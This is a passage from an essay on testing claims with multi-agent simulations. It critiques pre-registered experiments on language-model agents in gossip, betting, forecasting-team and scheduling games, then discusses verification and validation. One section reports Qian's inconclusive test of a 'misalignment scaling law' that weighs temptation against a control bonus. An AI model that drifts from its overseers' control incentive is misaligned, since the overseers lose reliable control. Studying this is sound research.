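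The gossip simulation described at the beginning has only one route. Its agents give to their partners 65% of the time on average, but an agent that has heard a bad report about its partner gives a fifth as often, or 13% of the time. The change per informed decision is therefore −0.52. With 10 agents, gossip reached 75% of decisions, so the formula gives an effect of 0.75 × −0.52 = −0.39. With 1,000 agents, it reached 1.3%, which gives −0.007. For a public record that reaches 93% of decisions, the formula gives −0.48. All three results agree with the effects Wu and Xiao measured.

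The agreement is unsurprising, because the program lets gossip act only in this way and fixes how strongly agents react to it. The formula is more useful for finding out why a mechanism weakens. Here the agents reacted as strongly as before but rarely had anything to react to. In another simulation, the program divided each loss of reputation by the number of agents, and the effect shrank from −0.43 to zero as the population grew. When Wu and Xiao removed the division, the effect stayed near −0.45.

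They also predicted how large a population gossip can serve. Let k be the chance that an agent's partner refuses to give in a round, f the number of agents the victim tells, and τ the number of rounds a report lasts. Each agent then receives about kf reports a round and holds about kfτ of them at any time. These reports concern N − 1 possible partners, so the chance of holding one about the current partner is roughly

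q ≈ kfτ / (N − 1).

If gossip counts as failing once q drops below a fixed level, it should fail at a population proportional to fτ. Telling twice as many agents, or remembering twice as long, should double that population. On logarithmic scales the relationship is a straight line with a slope, or exponent, of 1.

The first test gave an exponent of 0.245, outside the band that Wu and Xiao had registered. At that exponent, doubling fτ raises the critical population by less than a fifth. Each agent could hold only 20 reports, so new reports may have pushed out old ones too early. Wu and Xiao registered an amendment that gave agents unlimited memory and reran the test with ten seeds. The exponent was then 1.00, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.04.

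The first prediction was about agents with limited memory, and it is still wrong for them. The amendment also changed the program's criterion for when gossip has failed, from half of the highest level reached to fixed shares of informed decisions. Wu and Xiao acknowledge that the comparison can't show which of the two changes mattered. They offer a formula for the crowding out of old reports but do not show that it corrects the original data. The formula gives an exponent of about 0.4 or more in a rough calculation from the values of f and τ that they list, so crowding out may be only part of the explanation.

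The second test was also easier to pass because the program, with unlimited memory and a fixed threshold, meets the main assumptions behind the formula. The test therefore mostly checks whether the formula was derived correctly. A company whose agents have limited memory would learn more from the failed test.

### How language models react to gossip

Wu and Xiao measured how language models respond to a report about a partner, since a simulation's code doesn't reveal this. Each model could keep a credit or give it to the partner, who would receive three. In 24 decisions per condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always gave when it had no information about the partner, and never gave after a report that this partner had kept a credit earlier. When the same report was about somebody else, it still always gave. Five of the six model set-ups gave less often after a report about their partner, although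 Claude Opus 4.8 still gave half the time. The exception was a DeepSeek model with its reasoning mode switched off, which gave every time despite the report.

When such agents played full games as a society, they gave almost unanimously until the last round, whatever the payoffs, so there was nothing to gossip about. Wu and Xiao therefore added one agent scripted to refuse to give, and used a program to pass on the notes about it. With 8 agents, the gossip led to ten sanctions (refusals to give to an agent with a bad report), some of which provoked further sanctions. With 64 agents, the gossip did not reach the deciding agent in any of 945 decisions.

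The zero fits the prediction that coverage shrinks as population grows. But the number of scripted defectors stayed at one, so bad behaviour was eight times rarer in the larger society before gossip had any effect. The 945 decisions also arose in shared histories, so treating them as independent trials would overstate the evidence.

Wu and Xiao report that the formula predicted the total effect exactly at both sizes. At 64 agents, the match shows only that zero exposure produced zero effect. The comparison also leaves out the final round, in which agents refuse to give because they know nobody can retaliate. Over the whole run, both registered predictions failed.

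The wording of the reports also affected the results. Wu and Xiao told Claude Sonnet 5 that 25 participants had complained about the partner and that the population was 40, 200 or 1,000. When the message left out the percentage, the model gave 75%, 71% and 79% of the time, respectively, with no clear effect of population. When the message included the percentage, the model gave 0%, 96% and 100% of the time. A reputation system that displays percentages could have less effect as the population grows if the number of complaints stays the same.

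The two sets of messages also differed in tone, because the version with counts said that the partner "sometimes" kept the credit, while the version with percentages stated it outright. A smaller comparison used sentences that differed only in whether they included the percentage. After a report from three participants out of 1,000, adding "0.3%" raised giving from 0% to 88% in DeepSeek's reasoning mode, but only to 17% in GPT-5.5 and 4% in Gemini 3.5 Flash. The format matters for some models, but these results don't support a general rule about language models.

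Before testing DeepSeek with percentages, Wu and Xiao predicted that after three complaints it would give 40% of the time in a population of 40 and 68% of the time in a population of 200. The results were 50% and 71%. Wu and Xiao had interpolated between a low value for small populations and a high one for large populations, and they allowed an error of 20 points either way, so most smooth curves between those values would have passed. They also predicted that the stated population would not affect Claude Sonnet 5's responses, but this prediction failed on all four registered criteria. Follow-up tests suggested that small percentages have no effect on the model's responses and large ones change them sharply.

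The baseline rate of giving, measured without any information about the partner, rose from roughly 60% to 93% within days, although the model's name had not changed. A repeat of the main experiment confirmed the direction of the effects but missed its registered threshold for this baseline. Experimenters who test a mechanism and its control on different days could mistake such drift for an effect of the mechanism. Wu and Xiao recommend reporting the model version and date with every rate.

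### Predictions for code that somebody else wrote

Wu and Xiao also made predictions for the Axelrod-Python library, an outside collection of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If each player has a fixed total number of turns, more opponents mean fewer turns with each of them, and retaliation has less time to benefit the player who retaliates. For one group of strategies, they predicted that reciprocity would change from an advantage to a disadvantage between 24 and 48 players. Its advantage was +0.09 points per turn at 24 players and −1.58 at 48. When each match had a fixed length instead, reciprocity remained an advantage even with 96 players.

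All 20 registered values matched exactly. The program involves no chance, so this shows that Wu and Xiao understood the code and calculated correctly. For a published model with limited memory, they correctly predicted the shape of the curve but placed the turning point too early by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

The supplement lists twelve predictions or tests that failed, gave no clear answer or turned out to be badly designed. One prediction, about real people, was that reviewers at a machine-learning conference would leave a larger share of their reviews until the last 72 hours in busier subject areas, but the share was between 57% and 63% in all 21 areas.

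Several failures led to new rules, such as leaving out the final round when agents know it is the last. A theory that gains an exception after every failure can eventually explain any result, so Wu and Xiao freeze their checklist before the outside tests and count any explanation not on it as a failure. They limit their claims about language models to one family of donation games, the wordings they tried and the model versions they name.

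### A betting law tested on equally informed agents

Qian tested whether agents that know more about the world also earn more. The world is three fair coin tosses, so it has eight equally likely states. Each agent is a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 and sees some of the tosses. The agents bet into a common pool, and those who backed the correct state share it in proportion to their stakes.

Qian measures both knowledge and earnings in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. Learning the result of one fair toss is worth ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and growth of 0.693 nats doubles an agent's wealth. If agent a places a share bₐ(x) of its wealth on state x, and the average share across equally rich agents is B(x), its wealth is multiplied by bₐ(x)/B(x) when x occurs. The difference in average growth between agents a and c is then

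Gₐ − G_c = E[ln bₐ(X)] − E[ln b_c(X)],

because B(X) is the same for both and cancels. If each agent bets exactly the probabilities that its information justifies, the difference equals Iₐ − I_c, the difference in what they know.

Qian registered a prediction that the two sides would differ by at most 50 millinats (0.05 nats). The worst pair differed by 46 millinats. For that pair, the predicted ratio of the two agents' wealth was off by about 4.7% per round, which would compound to a factor of six over 40 rounds.

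The test was much weaker than this precision suggests. In all four set-ups, Qian gave every agent in a group the same amount of information, such as one or two tosses each, so the law predicted no gap between agents that answered correctly. Only one agent produced a noticeable gap, because it was too cautious after one of its signals. It claimed 1.301 nats of information, 0.085 less than the others. The growth gap differed from that 0.085 by 0.046, an error of more than half.

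The growth gap must then have been either 0.040 or 0.131 nats. Slight caution usually reduces an agent's growth by less than it reduces its claimed information, so 0.040 is more likely. In that case, the rival prediction that information makes no difference to growth would also have passed. Before the runs, Qian amended another test after noticing that equal information would make it meaningless, but left this one unchanged.

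Qian also describes growth and information as independently measured, but both come from the same stated probabilities, since Qian calculated growth from what those probabilities would earn as bets. The test is mainly evidence that the model can turn simple clues into correct probabilities.

| Qian's registered prediction | Limit set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in growth equal differences in claimed information | Error of at most 0.050 nats | Passed (0.046) |
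| An extra agent adds less to a larger group | Violation of at most 0.030 nats | Passed (0.019) |
| Two signals that are useless alone are valuable together | Gain of at least 0.347 nats | Passed (0.621) |
| No group grows faster than the uncertainty of the world allows | Excess of at most 0.020 nats | Passed (no excess) |
| Wealth in a live market follows information | Correct order in at least 4 of 5 seeds | Passed (4 of 5) |
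| Equally informed agents end equally rich | Gap of at most 10% in at least 4 of 5 seeds | Failed (2 of 5) |
| A population's misalignment follows a scaling law | At least six usable conditions and exponents near 1 and −1 | No answer (no usable conditions) |
| Reducing temptation works better than increasing control | A clear advantage at two settings | No answer (noise threshold undefined) |

The test of the ceiling on growth, 2.079 nats, could hardly have failed. At fair odds with eight equally likely states, the best possible bet multiplies the stake by eight, which is a growth of 2.079 nats. The test of diminishing returns passed partly because the model did worse when it was given more signals. A copy with two agents' signals could work out all three tosses and reached the ceiling. Adding a third agent's signals, which contained nothing new, lowered its growth to 1.769 nats.

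The test with two signals is more informative. One signal was a coin toss, and the other depended on both that toss and the state of the world. Neither was useful alone, but together they determined the state. The model achieved 90% of the possible gain.

The live market also had real differences in information. Three agents bet for 40 rounds, reading the same toss through sensors that were wrong 0%, 10% or 25% of the time. The agent with the perfect sensor ended with at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five seeds, although Qian's abstract says that the best-informed agent took the pool in only four. The complete ranking held in four seeds; in the fifth, the other two agents both ended with nothing. This supports the direction of the law but not its exact size, because the law predicts an advantage of 0.325 nats per round over the second agent, and anything above about 0.17 would have led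 to the same share.

In the failed test, two agents saw identical tosses and should have stayed equally rich. They did in two seeds, ended far apart in two others, and could not be compared in the fifth because nobody had bet on the state that occurred. Qian attributes the failure to the permanent elimination of any agent that stakes everything on the wrong state. But the poorer agent still held 25% and 37.5% of the pool in the two unequal seeds, so elimination can't explain those results.

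### A scaling law with no runs to test it

In the second half of Qian's study, 20 agents choose among 16 positions in a row. Position 0 gives a control bonus γ, and the other rewards rise to a peak of 12g at position 12. Agents also gain by choosing the same position as their neighbours. Qian defines misalignment as the average distance from position 0 and tests whether it is proportional to Vg/γ, where V is the variance of the agents' positions.

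The law applies only if agents remain spread out, so Qian required a variance of at least 5.31. The highest variance in 72 runs was 4.85, and the median was zero. None of the nine combinations of g and γ qualified, and the registered verdict was that the experiment was inconclusive. Two earlier attempts with a much smaller model were also inconclusive.

The agents crowded together, usually where the payout was highest. When the bonus was larger than the peak reward, all 20 agents chose position 0 in all eight seeds. When it was smaller, most groups settled at or near the peak. This is roughly the expected result if the agents can compare two payouts, since the instructions included them.

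In three combinations, one of the eight groups went to the bonus even though the peak gave a higher reward, and that group had the same seed each time. The seed did not control the model's sampling, so the repetition points to something the seed did fix, probably the starting positions. Qian instead suggests that chance in the model's early answers can decide where a group ends up.

The test of temptation against control failed because the registration defined the noise threshold using the usable conditions, and there were none. Qian labelled the results as exploratory rather than setting a new threshold afterwards. At one setting, lowering g by 0.5 moved every group to the bonus, while raising γ by 0.5 did not. But the change in g cut the peak reward by 6 points, twelve times the change in the bonus, so the comparison was biased in favour of reducing temptation.

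Qian amended the registration three times. One amendment corrected a rule that would have made the prediction about two useless signals impossible to satisfy. Qian made another after a first round of betting, in which the program could read only 36% of the live-market bets and replaced the rest with even bets on every state. Qian reran the faulty parts and kept the data that had passed the checks. This amendment came before the rerun but after the first results, so it was not fully blind. However, the fault was obvious enough to need correcting whatever the results.

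The whole experiment cost $138.76, so a researcher could afford to run it privately before registering the predictions. Qian did publish failures, which is some evidence that the results were not selected. The experiment as a whole was inconclusive under the registered decision rule, although Qian treats the betting predictions as confirmed within their own scope.

Qian limits both results to one model family and very small groups in the limitations section, but concludes more boldly that interventions "switch attractors, or they do nothing", meaning they either move the whole group or have no effect. The evidence comes from a game that rewards agents for standing together, which makes gradual change unlikely from the start.

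### Five team designs and predictions that were hard to fail

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's comparison of five team designs, whose accuracy did not differ significantly, also tested a prediction about the kind of error each design would make. The forecasting questions came from the betting site Polymarket, and their outcomes became known after the model's training data ended. The score was again the Brier score, which splits into three parts:

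Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Calibration error is high if, say, events given a 70% chance happen only half the time. Resolution is high if the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't.

| Design | Prediction | Calibration error | Resolution | Verdict of Nechepurenko and Shuvalov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents answer separately and the program averages | Moderate error, high resolution | 0.020 | 0.110 | Upheld |
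| Agents criticise one another's answers | Error and resolution both fall over the rounds | 0.020 | 0.100 | Partly upheld |
| One agent plans and combines the work of specialists | Low error, moderate resolution | 0.025 | 0.112 | Not upheld |
| Agents work in a fixed sequence | Both depend on the first stage | 0.013 | 0.109 | Upheld in its best case |
| Agents revise until they agree | Very low error relative to the agreed value, very low resolution | 0.026 | 0.094 | Upheld |

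They count three of the five predictions as upheld, including the partial success for mutual criticism. That count is generous, because only the prediction for separate answers clearly held. Teams that revised until they agreed had the lowest resolution, as predicted, but also the largest calibration error. The prediction for mutual criticism is about changes from round to round, but the evidence is a comparison of final answers across designs. The prediction for the fixed sequence allows for both a good and a bad first stage, so almost any result would fit it.

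Chance could also explain much of the pattern. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov divided the 100 questions into ten groups to calculate calibration error and resolution, and they warn against reading the exact values closely. They estimate that telling the agreement design apart from each of the others would take about 390 to 480 questions, and that most other pairs would need 1,100 to 2,500. Separate answers and the planning agent had almost identical scores, so telling them apart would take over a million questions.

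The repository doesn't establish when they made the predictions, either. The version they cite as a timestamp also contains the scripts for the sample-size estimates, which they present as a response to the results. An earlier version might show whether the predictions came before the results.

No design beat the market's own prices, which had a Brier score of 0.152 compared with 0.153 for the best team. The teams could see those prices but could not search the web, so they had little to add. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov have also entered the same five designs in Foresight Arena, a public forecasting contest they developed, where agents can search the web and must commit to a forecast before the outcome is known. The contest provides much stronger proof of timing than their repository. In their May 2026 paper, they expected a comparable sample to take several months and left the contest results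 for a later paper. They describe the completed study as a first trial of their method and do not claim a general law about team designs.

### Many seeded trials without a registered prediction

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, published in January 2026, reports far more runs, but its account of the experiments does not mention pre-registration. The agents must schedule meetings without double-booking anyone. They work on separate blocks of the timetable, and each block has a "pressure" score that rises with empty slots and double bookings. The agents do not exchange messages. They propose changes to high-pressure blocks, and the program accepts only changes that lower the pressure.

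This method solved 131 of 270 problems. Agents that discussed the schedule solved 30, and a hierarchical arrangement solved four. Working through the blocks in order solved one, as did working through them at random. Differences this large are not due to chance, and registering the main comparison would have done little more to rule chance out.

Registration would have been more useful for judging the competitors. The hierarchical arrangement always chose the block with the highest pressure, which was often the hardest to improve. If the program rejected a change, the agent chose the same block again, and two-thirds of these runs ended with no accepted changes. Skipping a block after a failed attempt might have helped considerably. The pressure method also used about 16 times as many tokens per trial as the hierarchy. Registration could have shown whether the author chose this version of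 the hierarchy before or after seeing it fail, but it would not have made the comparison fairer.

The paper concludes that such coordination is a "simpler and more effective foundation for multi-agent AI", but acknowledges that the results may not carry over to tasks that lack a measurable local score or need long-range planning.

The evidence for temporal decay, the second idea in the title, is much weaker. With decay, the system's confidence in a finished block fades, so agents return to it. The full system solved 29 of 30 easy problems, and the version without decay solved 26 (p = 0.35). A version that lacked decay and two other features solved 27. In three other batches of 30 easy problems, the full system solved 25, 28 and 25. Its results therefore varied by up to four problems between batches, more than the three-problem difference between the versions with and without decay.

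According to the abstract, these tests "suggest temporal decay is beneficial". A registered prediction with a planned sample size would have made it harder to present this result as support for temporal decay. Detecting a real difference between 97% and 87% with 80% power takes about 116 trials per arm, nearly four times as many as the paper used.

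## Which claims a simulation can support

The 100 runs of the task board are good evidence that a board can reduce repeated work, but very weak evidence that a board will cut your company's repeated work by 13 points.

### Five claims about one board

The table lists five claims, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A board can reduce repeated work | A few pairs of runs of a program that somebody has checked | A bug, or an artefact that lowers repetition without the board's help |
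| A board reduces repeated work by at least 3 points in every team of 5 to 40 agents with 100 to 400 tasks | A sweep of that range with enough seeds, repeated under other plausible rules | One combination in the range where the whole interval lies below 3 points |
| In the model, a board leaves less repeated work than a central scheduler | Both mechanisms on the same seeds, with the same outside information and equal tuning | A better-tuned scheduler that does as well |
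| Repeated work at the company fell in March because its agents read one another's claims | Company records that match the model in several respects, and evidence against other causes | Another cause that fits the records better |
| If the company gives its 40 agents a board, repeated work will fall by 20 to 28 points | A live trial, or earlier predictions of live results that came true | A live result outside the band |

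Simulation runs can support or refute the first three claims, which are about the program. The last two are about the company, so testing them also requires data from outside the program.

The fourth claim is hard to establish. Suppose the company introduced its board in March, repeated work fell, and the simulation reproduces the fall. If managers also loaded a much longer task list that month, the list could have caused the fall, because agents collide less often when they have more tasks to choose from. The company's logs could help separate the two causes, because if agents were using the board, the logs should often show them reading a claim and then choosing a different task.

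The order isn't strict, because people can sometimes predict what they can't explain. Physicists knew how a gas expands with heat long before they could explain why in terms of moving molecules. A consultant who has watched 50 companies introduce boards might predict the result at the next one without knowing why boards work.

*Phases of methodological research in biostatistics* (Heinze, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar order for statistical methods, modelled on the four phases of drug development. In the first phase, researchers give a logical argument that a new method is valid. The method then passes tests in a few settings in the second phase and in a wide range of settings in the third. In the fourth, researchers know when to prefer the method and when to avoid it. Heinze and colleagues classified the articles in one volume of each of four journals. Second-phase articles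 dominated in three of the journals, and very few articles reached the fourth phase. Most of the coordination studies described so far would also belong to the second phase.

### Counterexamples and proofs of possibility

One well-checked simulation can refute the statement that a mechanism always works. For example, "a shared board always reduces repeated work" is false because the board has no benefit when an agent's claim on a task takes a full round to appear. Objecting that nobody would call such a slow list a board narrows the statement to boards that show each claim before the next agent chooses, which makes it more useful.

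No number of successes can prove a claim in the same way. Suppose the board helps in all 300 combinations of settings drawn at random from a sweep's ranges. By the earlier formula for an unbroken series of successes, it could still fail in up to 1% of the combinations within those ranges. If the sweep stopped at 40 agents, the successes give no direct evidence about teams of 400.

One of the best-known counterexamples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated housing, which Sugden (2000) examines in detail in *Credible Worlds*. Pennies and dimes stand for two groups of people on a board of 64 squares, with some squares left empty. A coin stays where it is if, say, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. By the time no coin needs to move, the board is usually sharply segregated, even though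 the rule allows coins to stay where they are in a minority. Sugden programmed the model and got the same result.

Schelling showed, in Sugden's terms, that mild preferences *could* cause segregation. This refutes the argument that a segregated city must result from deliberate policy or strong prejudice. The model doesn't establish what segregated any real city, which may have had plenty of both. Showing that mild preferences actually cause segregation takes evidence about real people.

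Something possible in a program may be impossible in reality. Arnold (2015), in *How Models Fail*, gives the example of a perpetual motion machine, which is logically possible but contradicts the laws of nature. He applies the point to a simulation by Rudolf Schüßler in which selfish agents cooperate even though cheats can leave their partners at any time. Leaving does the cheats little good, because most of the agents looking for a new partner are cheats too. Schüßler wanted to challenge the sociological view that a society of rational egoists cannot sustain cooperation. Arnold replies that a sociologist could dismiss the result as an artefact of a model that leaves out human psychology.

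Whether that reply succeeds depends on the sociologist's reasons. If the sociologist argues that agents cannot divide up work without a manager because no agent sees the whole picture, the simulated board is a counterexample to that reasoning. But the simulation does not contradict a report that the company's agents have never done this in two years of trying.

### When a simulated failure is informative

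According to a common view, a mechanism's failure under favourable simulated conditions is more informative than its success. If the board can't help agents that read it instantly and never crash, it will hardly help real ones. The reasoning assumes that the live effect can only be smaller than the simulated one:

live effect ≤ simulated effect.

If the simulated reduction is an upper bound on the live reduction, a simulated reduction of 1 point rules out a live reduction of 3 points. With a simulated reduction of 13 points, the live reduction could be anything up to 13 points, including none.

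Failing a favourable simulation is stronger evidence about whether a mechanism works than passing one, as some invented probabilities illustrate. Suppose half of all proposed mechanisms work in live use, and that 95% of those that work and 70% of those that don't would pass a favourable simulation. A pass then raises the probability that a mechanism works from 50% to 58%, while a failure lowers it to 14%.

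But this calculation assumes that the simulation rarely fails a good mechanism, and it often will if the model omits something the mechanism needs. In the version of the task board where agents take turns and finished tasks vanish at once, the board doesn't help because there are no collisions to prevent. Wu and Xiao's language models were so generous in full games that they had nothing to report through gossip until the researchers added a scripted defector. Without the defector, a null result would have been no evidence about gossip among agents that cheat. If a simulation passes 30% of good mechanisms and 30% of bad ones, a failure leaves the probability that the mechanism is good unchanged, at 50%.

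It can also be hard to tell which conditions are favourable. Random picks are unfavourable to the board, though they seem harmless, because the board prevents far more repetition when every agent prefers the same task. In Galan and Izquierdo's version of the metanorms model, reducing noise by lowering the rate of copying errors made the norm collapse sooner.

Before reporting a failure, the researcher should check that the model contains the problem the mechanism is meant to solve. One way is to add an arm with a mechanism that ought to work, such as a scheduler that gives each agent a different task. If the scheduler doesn't reduce repeated work either, the board's failure is probably due to the model.

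### Explanation, credibility and robustness

The modeller Joshua Epstein gives simulation a central place in explanation. In his view, nobody has explained a social pattern until they have shown how individual agents could produce it in a reasonable time. Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, condenses this into the motto "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it", or in logical notation

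∀x (¬Gx ⊃ ¬Ex),

where Gx means that somebody has generated pattern x from rules for agents, and Ex that somebody has explained it.

He criticizes the kind of economics that explains a pattern by showing that it is an equilibrium, a state that no individual has a reason to leave. Twenty agents who each work on a different one of 20 tasks are in equilibrium if repeating a colleague's task earns nothing. But agents who pick at random have about a 1 in 43 million chance of reaching that state in a single round. Calling it an equilibrium explains why the division of work would last but not how the agents could arrive at it, and a simulation of the board shows one way they could.

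Epstein rejects the converse of his motto. A program that produces a pattern is only a candidate explanation, because several sets of rules may produce the same pattern. A simulation of the ancient Anasazi people might reproduce their settlements with agents "stumbling around backward and blindfolded", but nobody would accept that as the explanation. He suggests laboratory experiments with people to decide which rules are plausible. He also proposed having a computer search for rules that fit. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) develops this approach, starting from the target pattern and evolving agents that generate it. If such searches find many candidates, choosing among them will matter more.

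Epstein points out that every run is a strict deduction, since the program and the seed together determine each step. Generalizing from many runs is therefore induction over a sample of deductions. Simulation results can be so certain and still be wrong about the world partly because these sound deductions start from the programmer's assumptions.

Sugden argues that models such as Schelling's are invented worlds rather than simplified pictures of reality, and that only inductive inference can get from them to conclusions about the real world. People can be more confident in that inference when the model is a credible account of what could have been true. In a passage quoted in the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling*, he adds that a model's assumptions must be consistent with one another and with what is known about real causes.

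By this standard, an agent that sometimes forgets the board is credible, because coding agents do have such lapses. A shared file that 20 agents can lock without ever waiting is not credible, given Cursor's experience. The standard's weakness is that credibility depends on what the reader already knows. Before Cursor published that experience, many readers would probably have found a board that never made agents wait credible.

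The biologist Richard Levins suggested in 1966 that modellers should trust a result more when several models with different simplifications produce it. The philosopher Michael Weisberg later turned this idea into a procedure. Researchers look for a result that the models share, identify the structure they have in common, and connect the two in a conditional statement. For the task board, the statement might be that, other things being equal, if agents see each other's claims before choosing a task and usually respect them, the team repeats less work. A company can check in its own logs whether its agents meet those conditions. But if none of the models includes waiting, their shared result is no evidence that the board saves time.

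Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. By "verify" they meant prove the model true, not check that a program follows its specification. Proof would require a closed system, in which researchers know everything that affects the outcome, and natural systems are open. A model can also match past observations because two errors cancel out, and a different model may match them equally well. Agreement with observations therefore confirms a model only in part.

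A company's team of agents is also an open system, because the provider updates the language model, the servers slow down, and people add urgent tasks. A simulation that matched last month's repeated work could be far off next month. Researchers can still show that a model is close enough for a particular use, but the test depends on the use. A program that illustrates collisions to managers mainly has to be clear. A program for studying the mechanism has to produce results that hold up under parameter sweeps and deliberate attempts to break them. An explanation has to reproduce an observed pattern through plausible causes, and a forecast has to succeed on data the modeller hasn't seen. Passing one test doesn't count as passing another. A researcher who adjusts the simulation until it matches the March logs may have found an explanation, but may also have fitted it to chance events that month.

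### The record of simulated cooperation

Arnold argues that simulations of the evolution of cooperation have largely failed tests against the real world. He concentrates on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating in any one round, but both do better if they cooperate throughout. In the early 1980s, Axelrod invited people to submit strategies for a computer tournament. TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move, won that tournament and a second one. Axelrod drew general advice from the results, such as to punish cheating but also to forgive it.

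Little of that advice applied generally. In a tournament the economist Ken Binmore considered among all strategies up to a certain level of complexity, GRIM won, and GRIM never forgives. According to Arnold, almost none of Axelrod's conclusions held across variants of the model. The exception was a result about the stability of TIT FOR TAT that Axelrod had proved mathematically.

Arnold's main complaint is that the models also explained almost nothing in the real world. Axelrod applied his model to the unofficial truces between enemy trenches in the First World War, but Arnold finds that it added nothing to the historical study Axelrod relied on. In 1987, the biologist Manfred Milinski used the game to explain why sticklebacks approach a predator together. Arnold reports that ten years later Milinski and a colleague more or less conceded that nobody could get the data to test this explanation.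 Lee Dugatkin's 1997 survey of animal cooperation listed more than two dozen variants of the model, but Arnold found no successful applications in it. He includes his own doctoral simulations in the criticism, saying that a catchy name made their results seem more interesting than they were.

The best reply comes from Zollman's review of *Explaining Altruism*, the 2008 book in which Arnold made an earlier version of the argument. Arnold had listed four uses of simulation: showing that something is possible, exploring candidate causes, predicting, and explaining. Zollman answers that modellers often aim only at the first two, so they should not be faulted for failing to predict or explain. Their models leave out relevant causes in order to study a few in isolation, as physics does when it assumes a frictionless plane. Zollman adds that at least two laboratory studies of helping behaviour cited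 simulations as their inspiration. He also suggests that the fragility of the results may be realistic, since altruism often fails to develop among people.

In his 2015 article, Arnold accepts that models must simplify. But he argues that a model should include every cause that could decide the question, unless researchers can separate the effect of the modelled causes from the rest, which they usually can't do for these games. If the aim is only to illustrate how reciprocity works, he writes, one model is enough.

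Zollman is right that showing something is possible is a legitimate aim, and his examples show that abstract models can lead to useful experiments. But decades of new variants did little to turn possibilities into explanations, as Arnold argues. Arnold's evidence on animals comes mainly from publications between 1997 and 2003, so it can't rule out later successes. Zollman's point about fragility also needs data, because a model that often fails to produce cooperation is realistic only if it fails in the same circumstances as people do.

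Researchers who study software agents have less excuse for leaving their models untested than those who study animals, because a company can log every claim its agents read and every task they then chose. Researchers watching a stickleback turn back have no such record of why it did.

### From "can" to "will"

A claim of possibility can turn into a prediction within a single paper, through small edits that each seem harmless. The results section of a paper on task boards might read, "In the model, teams of 20 agents with 200 tasks repeated 13 percentage points less work with the board." In the discussion, this might become "boards reduce repeated work in teams of agents", which leaves out the model and the settings. The abstract might then read "task boards will make AI teams 13% more productive". The claim is now a prediction about real teams, and it replaces repeated work with productivity,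 which the researcher never measured.

Arnold criticises Rendell and colleagues for overgeneralising from a tournament whose results they published in 2010. Players could try one of 100 options for themselves, copy other players, or use an option they already knew. Players using the most successful strategies learned almost entirely by copying. Rendell and colleagues wrote that the generality of the underlying problem "lends confidence" that the insights may be quite general. Arnold answers that a general problem does not guarantee general conclusions. Copying a good choice harmed nobody in the tournament, because any number of players could use the same option without exhausting it, but an agent that copied its neighbour's choice from a task list would repeat work the neighbour was already doing.

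Readers can mistake a simulation for a forecast even when its authors warn against it. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, simulated how growth in population and industry could end in collapse. The report said that its graphs were not exact predictions, but also that the model was developed enough to be of some use to decision-makers. Many readers took it as a forecast, and critics attacked it as one.

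Researchers can also weaken a claim when someone challenges it. Arnold describes a retreat to "false modesty", in which researchers in a tradition first promise explanations and later say they never claimed to have any. The task-board researcher could do the same by advertising a 13% gain in the abstract and then telling a critic that the paper only explored a possibility. A reader can check which claim the evidence supports by asking what result would have counted against the sentence in the abstract. If the board had failed in all 50 seeds, the researcher would have had to withdraw the claim about the model. The claim about real teams could still have been true, because the experiment never tested it.

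## Inferring a live effect from a simulated one

Before a company relies on the board, someone has to check that the program resembles the company's agents and estimate how far the live result could be from the simulated one, and running more seeds doesn't help with either task.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a program matches its specification. For the task board, the researcher can run the program with a single agent, which should never repeat work. The researcher can also check that 20 agents without the board finish about 19.1 different tasks in the first round, as the formula requires. Validation means comparing the model with its target. Under the specification, the simulated agents share the board without ever waiting, so the program would pass every verification test despite this flaw.

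A researcher can validate a simulation's inputs, its agents' behaviour or its aggregate outcomes. The inputs include task lengths and the one-in-ten chance of forgetting, which the researcher could replace with a rate measured from the company's logs. To validate behaviour, the researcher could show a real agent 100 boards recorded during simulated runs and compare its picks with the simulated agents' picks. The aggregate outcome here is the team's share of repeated work.

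Aggregates are usually the easiest to check, but a small sample can make the check almost worthless. Suppose repeated work varies between live projects with a standard deviation of 6 points. With only three projects, the 95% interval extends about 15 points either side of the live average, so nearly any model would pass a test that requires only no significant difference. It is better to decide beforehand how close the model has to be, say within 2 points, and accept it only if the whole interval for the difference lies inside that range.

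### Two models that fit the same figure

A model that precisely matches one aggregate figure is still only weakly supported if many other models match it too. Suppose the company already has a board and its logs show 11% repeated work. One model reproduces this figure with agents that all prefer the most obvious task and forget the board one time in ten. Another reproduces it with agents that pick at random and forget the board nearly four times in ten. Removing the board raises repeated work to 95% in the first model, an increase of 84 points, and to about 18% in the second, an increase of about 7 points.

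Other patterns in the logs can distinguish the two. The team wastes about two pieces of work in every round when picks are obvious, whereas with random picks most of the waste comes in the last few rounds, when the list is short. The logs may also show how often agents open the board.

McCulloch, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Agent-Based Models using Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, call this problem equifinality and consider it common in agent-based models, which tend to have many settings. They demonstrate their method on Sugarscape, a model in which agents roam a grid looking for sugar. They ran the model with known settings, treated the resulting population of 66 agents as an observation, and tried to recover the settings from it. The method gave the highest probability to a maximum vision of seven squares and a slightly lower probability to the true value, six. The model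 had produced the observation itself, so it matched the observed system perfectly.

Matching several patterns helps, but it may not be enough. In a model of territorial birds, McCulloch and colleagues used three observed patterns, including the average numbers of birds and vacant territories. The first stage of their method narrowed the estimate of a bird's chance of surviving a scouting trip to between 0.961 and 0.993, but it ruled out none of the values they considered for how often birds go scouting, which ranged from never to half the time.

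### The error that more seeds cannot remove

Statisticians who work with models of physical systems treat the gap between model and reality as a quantity to estimate. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), Kennedy and O'Hagan developed a method for this and applied it to data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. In a simple form of their approach, an observation z made under conditions x is

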